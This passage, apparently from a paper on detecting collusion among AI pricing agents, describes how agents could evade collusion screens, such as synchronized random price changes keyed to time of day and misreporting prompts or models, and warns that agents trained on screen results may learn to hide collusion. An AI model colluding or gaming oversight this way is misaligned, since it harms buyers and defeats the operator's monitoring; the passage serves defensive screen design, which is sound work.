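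Software may avoid some screens more easily than human managers can. Suppose the two sellers in the earlier example, who each earn 20 at the monopoly price of 10, vary their prices together at random with a standard deviation of 0.95. The coefficient of variation of their prices rises to 0.095, the same as for perch after the cartel ended, but their average profit falls by less than 1%. Human managers would have to keep agreeing on the changes, whereas two programs could base them on something both can observe, such as the time of day. A screen that checked whether prices followed costs would be harder to evade in this way.

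Structural screens for agents are also easier to game than those for human firms. A seller can reword its prompt or misreport its model in minutes, whereas a cartel can't easily change the number of firms in its industry. An operator should give more weight to conditions it controls or measures itself, such as message channels, the delay in the price feed and the number of sellers bidding for each order, because sellers can't change the results of these checks much even if they know about them.

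For behavioural screens, the operator could publish the general rules but keep the cut-offs secret and change them from time to time. It should also avoid training agents on the screen's results, since the agents might learn to hide collusion even if no seller wanted them to. The hardest screen to game compares actual prices with a competitive price estimated from a simulation. An agent can pass it by charging less, which is what the operator wants, or by making the estimate too high. To prevent inflated estimates, the operator should use its own cost data instead of sellers' figures.
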